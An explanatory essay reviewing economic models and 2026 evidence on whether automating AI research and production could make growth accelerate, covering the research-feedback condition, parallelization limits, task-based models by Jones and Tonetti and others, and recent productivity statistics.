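A forecaster can try to estimate the elasticity from what companies buy. If they shift their spending strongly towards whichever input becomes cheaper, the elasticity is high. Data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 support opposite conclusions, depending on how researchers measure computing power. The estimate is about 2.6 if they use the total amount, but about zero if they count the experiments it could run that are nearly as large as the biggest AI models. Much of these data are guesses, including the share of computing power that each company used for research.

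Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models equally. But researchers can already predict some of what large models will do from very small ones, and AI systems might become much better at such predictions, though nobody yet knows how much better.

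Computing power also affects the generation time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and a company with fixed computing power cannot shorten them by adding researchers. It could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of starting again, or find training methods that need less computation. Either would shorten the generation time, though probably not without limit. Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow research, as weak links do in the wider economy.

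### A million researchers on one problem

A single developer could soon have the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. If they reached expert level without costing more to run, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low.

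Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million is far outside the range in which anyone has measured λ. It would speed up progress 100-fold if λ is 0.5, but 400,000-fold if λ is 1.40. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their calculation from today's pace of progress and ignoring the initial jump. They also warn that the equations may not apply to such large amounts of research labour.

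Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a lower λ would not solve the problem, because any λ above zero would still imply that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. At any moment, only so many researchers can do useful work.

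Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more computing power. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies, and if it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

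The equation can include this idea by assuming that doubling A raises the number of AI researchers who can usefully work together by less than 100%. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the equation still produces a singularity as long as the increase is more than 65%. If the increase were only 50%, growth would slow down instead.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's notes immediately, so replacing human researchers with AI could raise the limit a great deal. But the copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

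Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because individual AI researchers will also become more able. The disagreement is mainly about timing, and an experiment could help settle it. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. A short time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

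### Thorstad's demand for evidence

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally to the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that this would require a long period of accelerating growth, an extraordinary claim for which defenders of the hypothesis have not given strong enough evidence. He adds that ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can stop progress, physical limits exist, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

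The growing difficulty of finding ideas is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, a millionfold increase. Dividing the logarithm of a million by the logarithm of 18 gives a λ/β of nearly 5, well above the threshold of 1, because chips improved much faster than the research effort grew, even as ideas became much harder to find. The ratio for labour alone would be lower, because they measured effort by total research spending, which also pays for equipment.

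The argument from linear gains depends on the choice of units, as with chess programs and their Elo scores. Anyone using such gains as evidence has to say which scale matters for research ability.

Thorstad's call for direct evidence is better justified. Estimates of λ and β come from data on human researchers, whose numbers grew gradually along with their computing power. Nobody has measured either parameter for research done by AI systems alone. Even if λ exceeds β, the equation predicts only that the number of AI researchers of fixed ability will grow, which is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

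### What laboratories reported in 2026

The condition λ > β applies when AI systems do all of the research. By the second half of 2026, they were doing a substantial part of it at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked.

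These figures imply very different amounts of extra research. If total effort is the sum of AI and human work, an AI share of 26% raises it by 35%. If a day of an agent's running time were worth a day of human work, OpenAI's figure would mean effort had more than quadrupled. If Anthropic's share of code were the AI share of work, effort would have risen at least fivefold.

None of the three measures how much research AI contributes. Writing code is only one part of research, and an agent that runs all day may achieve less than a person does in an hour, or more than a person does in a week. OpenAI also noted that its computing power had grown over the same period and that people still had to steer its research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers could complete in hours or days.

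They conclude that automation has not yet made AI progress self-sustaining, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Extending the recent trend in METR's time horizons, they find that AI systems could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Research would still not be fully automated if people were needed to choose projects or judge results.

Companies could provide much better evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. This would help to estimate λ/β and show whether experiments are holding research back. Ord suggests also requiring companies to report their generation times, both for a model's main training and the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers.

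## Models of AI in the whole economy

AI research is a small part of the economy. Even if AI systems did all of that research, people would still have to build houses, deliver goods and look after patients until machines could do those jobs too. Economists therefore often describe production as a list of tasks and work out how output changes as machines take over more of them. Depending on the assumptions, these task-based models predict annual growth of anywhere from about 2%, the American average for income per person since 1870, to 30% or more.

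### What free software would add

In a task-based model, firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The effect of better machines depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If this elasticity is below 1, every scarce task limits total output. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free bookkeeping can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can make.

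Divide the economy's tasks into two groups, and let X and Z be the amount of work in each. For e below 1, let p = (1 − e)/e. Output Y then satisfies

Y^(−p) = aX^(−p) + bZ^(−p)

where a and b set the importance of each group. If markets are competitive, the share s of all income that the second group earns equals its share of the sum on the right.

Now suppose machines make the second group of tasks unlimited and free, while the first stays as it is. As Z grows without limit, Z^(−p) falls to zero, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old value. Output is that sum raised to the power −1/p, so it rises by the factor

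(1 − s)^(−1/p) = (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

The table shows this factor for several elasticities.

| Income share of the free tasks | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the formula to software in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so with e = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. They also consider office work and other thinking jobs, which they put at a third of output. With e = 0.3, making all of that work free would raise output by less than a fifth.

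The formula leaves out what happens to the people who used to do the automated tasks. If the displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the second example would be about 48% instead of 19%. The actual gain would probably be between the two, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

Weak links also make losses larger than gains. In the example with e = 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by 2%, but cutting the software supply to a tenth of today's level would reduce it by 15%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits and bring its dangers sooner. For example, someone who used AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

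### Asking a chatbot about 1950

To apply the model to AI, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines took over tasks in the past, which no statistical agency records. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list, for each sector, at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres in a car factory. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade.

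By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines replaced people each year in 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

In the model, a firm gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when a machine costs the same as a worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that does not come from extra labour and equipment.

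This share is uncertain. In a February talk on an earlier version of the work, Jones and Tonetti put automation's contribution to past growth at around half (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). The results also depend heavily on the chatbot's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their estimated advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times.

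The instructions to the chatbot may have made automation look more complete than it is. For the car industry, for example, they covered only tasks that existed in 1950 as well as today, which leaves out newer work that people still do, such as programming the robots. Jones and Tonetti would treat robot programming as a new way of doing an old task.

### Growth of 2.6% or 13%

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. Higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in factories, offices and research itself. In the baseline, machines keep improving at the pace they have in American private business since 1950. In the fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

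In the March 2026 version of the baseline, income per person is growing by 2.5% a year in 2075. Jones gives slightly higher results in slides for a talk in May, with growth rising from 2% to 2.3%, then 2.6% and eventually 3%. Compared with steady 2% growth, income in 2060 is 13% higher in the March version and 15% higher in the May slides.

In the fastest scenario, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth starts at 4.7% a year and rises to 7.3% and then 13%. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040. In the March version, income in this scenario becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

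If people always had to do the last few percent of tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines could do everything, growth would explode. In their baseline, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so the near-term forecast does not depend on which is right.

The long-term forecast is much more fragile. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth explodes if

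(0.5% + x/(1 − e)) / 3%

is greater than 1, where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With e = 0.3 and x = 1.7%, the result is 0.98. With x = 1.8% it is 1.02. Nobody could measure the pace of automation that precisely, least of all by asking a chatbot. Even just below the threshold, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

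### Does the past contain anything like AI?

Most objections to these forecasts are that they take the pace of automation and the elasticity from a period without general-purpose AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey notes that the model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so companies cannot concentrate research on the tasks that hold them back. But if a shortage of nurses limited the growth of health care, investors would have a strong reason to pay for nursing robots.

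The single stock of ideas also means that the model cannot represent AI systems improving AI faster than other technologies. AI might change the research equation too, for example by helping scientists combine earlier findings. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose number would grow with investment. This would change the model less than it seems, since the model's machines can already replace workers completely at any automated task. The model still lacks a machine that becomes able to do thousands of different tasks at once.

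The blog Bayesian Investor raises that possibility. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten as examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of their examples that economic growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blog also points out that most of the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI systems could have had much effect.

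Jones and Tonetti have a serious case for using past technologies to forecast the effects of AI. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains, electricity, engines, computers and the internet each changed many kinds of work, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has risen by a far smaller factor. Jones also notes that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot race in the desert showed that they could work.

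Good evidence also supports a low elasticity. If e is below 1, the share of income that goes to an input should fall when the input becomes much cheaper, even though people use far more of it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily machines can replace labour in general, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model these estimates are upper limits for e, because the estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks. The later version of the model apparently uses a value of 0.2.

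The evidence on elasticity is stronger than the evidence on the future pace of automation, because researchers could observe how the economy responded to an enormous fall in computer prices. Machines that can learn almost any job have never existed, so past data cannot show how quickly they would take over the remaining tasks. The model predicts steady growth of 2% if automation continues at its old pace, but this is no evidence that the pace will stay the same.

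### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what growth models imply if the last weak links disappear. They revised the review in 2025. Their main finding is that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even without faster research. Today, extra machines soon run short of workers to operate them. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, the stock of machines K would grow by

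dK/dt = (iA − d)K

where A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, i is the share of output that society invests, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year.

Full automation would not bring 30% growth by itself. Suppose a dollar of machines produces 40 cents a year (roughly today's ratio of output to capital), society invests 20% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. Growth is then 3% a year. To reach 30%, a dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year, or 70 cents if society invested half of its output. But if research keeps raising A, the output per dollar of machines, growth keeps accelerating, because each generation of machines produces new machines faster than the one before.

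Limited land and raw materials would slow this growth less than one might expect, because they account for less than 5% of income today. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, where that share stays at 5% and machines do all the work, technology that improves by 1% a year would sustain growth of 20% a year. The same improvement sustains growth of about 1.5% a year when machines account for a third of income and the number of workers is fixed. Resources would limit growth more if they became harder to replace as output grew.

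Automating research without automating production would have less certain effects. Whether automated research can cause explosive growth depends on the ratio λ/β, which one well-known estimate puts at about a third for the economy as a whole. With that value, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Technology could still progress rapidly for a while first, as companies start using computers for research, and this might bring full automation of production closer.

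*GATE* is Epoch AI's model of how AI spending, automation and output feed back into one another. It combines chips and better software into a single quantity called effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for each of those tasks. In the model, companies face higher costs if they build factories or data centres too fast, and users can add a scarce resource such as land.

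*GATE* can assume either that all displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining jobs or that they leave the workforce for good. As the office work example shows, this choice can make a large difference before automation is complete. The model leaves out progress unrelated to AI, so it may understate growth in the early years. It also uses a fixed list of tasks, which AI takes over by a simple rule as computing power grows. The speed of automation therefore depends mainly on users' estimates of how much computing power the hardest tasks require, and nobody knows the actual amount.

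Some newer models suggest that weak links affect the timing of full automation more than whether it happens. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over all tasks even when e is below 1. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

### From 2% to 30%

The pace of automation accounts for most of the gap between the forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as the shares of income that go to labour and machines stay steady, output per worker grows by

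x/(1 − e) + g

Here x is again the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g covers other sources of growth, such as people getting better at their jobs. For American private business since 1950, x is 1.7%, e is 0.3 and g is about −0.1%, which gives growth of 2.3% a year.

For growth of 30%, x, the rate at which machines take over the tasks that people still do, would have to be 21% a year. Machines would then take over half of those tasks in just over three years, compared with 41 years at the historical pace. This is about 12 times as fast as the pace since 1950, and it has to include physical work, because office work would soon run out.

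Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity, but the elasticity makes much less difference in this calculation. If e were 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's data would imply that g is about −0.9%. The historical pace of automation would then give growth of 2.5%, and growth of 30% would still require an x of about 15%. The elasticity matters more for a large one-time change. If AI took over tasks worth half of all income within a few years and then stalled, output would rise by 19% with e = 0.2 and double with e = 0.5.

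Once machines can do everything, e no longer matters. Growth then depends on a third assumption, about how quickly machines can produce more machines. Someone who expects robots to replace nearly all labour by 2035 could still forecast growth of 5% if those robots took years to pay for themselves. Engineers may be able to estimate this speed better than economists, since it depends on the cost of motors, mines and power stations.

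### A low estimate from 2024

Forecasts for the next few years usually leave out these feedback loops. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the following decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 15%, which is close to his figures, productivity rises by about 0.75% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and got 0.7 points a year.

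The method is reasonable for small changes, but it needs a good estimate of how much work AI will affect. Acemoglu based his estimate on studies of early chatbots, which mostly helped people with short pieces of writing, coding and customer service. By November 2026, the best models could complete about half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person a working week, so his estimate of the share of work AI can affect is probably much too low. His productivity forecast could still be close if companies are slow to change how they work.

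### Productivity and output in 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and their total output rose by 2.6%. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947.

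These figures contradict the dates in Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth starts at 4.7% a year in about 2020 and should be around 6% by now. The scenario could still describe the future if the acceleration starts later, but growth would then reach 13% after 2040 rather than in 2040, and the scenario's other dates would also be later.

The figures cannot be used to tell the slower forecasts apart. Jones and Tonetti's baseline differs from steady 2% growth by less than 0.1 percentage points this early. Acemoglu's estimated effect is about as small, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points is hard to detect when productivity growth varies so much from year to year. The first official estimate for the year to the third quarter, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one, and this single month's revision was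 several times the yearly effect that Acemoglu predicted.

Economists read the same data differently. In March 2026, Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised figures were showing signs of gains from AI. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that Jason Furman judged the overall effect "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years. Employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May to AI, up from 4.5% in 2025, but companies may find it easier to blame AI than weak sales.

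Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Few companies could therefore have produced a large effect so far. Low use fits the view that organisations change slowly, but it also fits a forecast of rapid growth later, since three quarters of businesses have yet to start.

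Productivity in individual industries is a little more informative. In manufacturing, it fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter. Manufacturing should be one of the first industries where productivity jumps if general-purpose robots are already replacing factory workers on a large scale. The lack of a jump is evidence against the idea that machines have begun to take over physical work quickly, but not against a forecast that they will do so around 2030.

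Labour's share of income could eventually help distinguish between the models. It falls towards zero in most of Trammell and Korinek's scenarios for fully automated production, but stays near its present level in Jones and Tonetti's baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. However, the share has been falling since about 2000, long before modern AI, so another low figure is only weak evidence. A fall of several points within a few years, along with faster growth, would be much harder to explain without automation.

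Growth over the next few years will be a better test. If growth rises smoothly from about 2.5% today to 30% in 2040, it has to double roughly every four years, reaching 5% in about 2030 and 10% in about 2034. Growth of 3% in 2030 would therefore be evidence against a smooth acceleration, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. Trammell and Korinek point out that if automated research sets off the acceleration, economic statistics may give very little warning, because most of the early progress would happen inside laboratories before reaching factories and shops.
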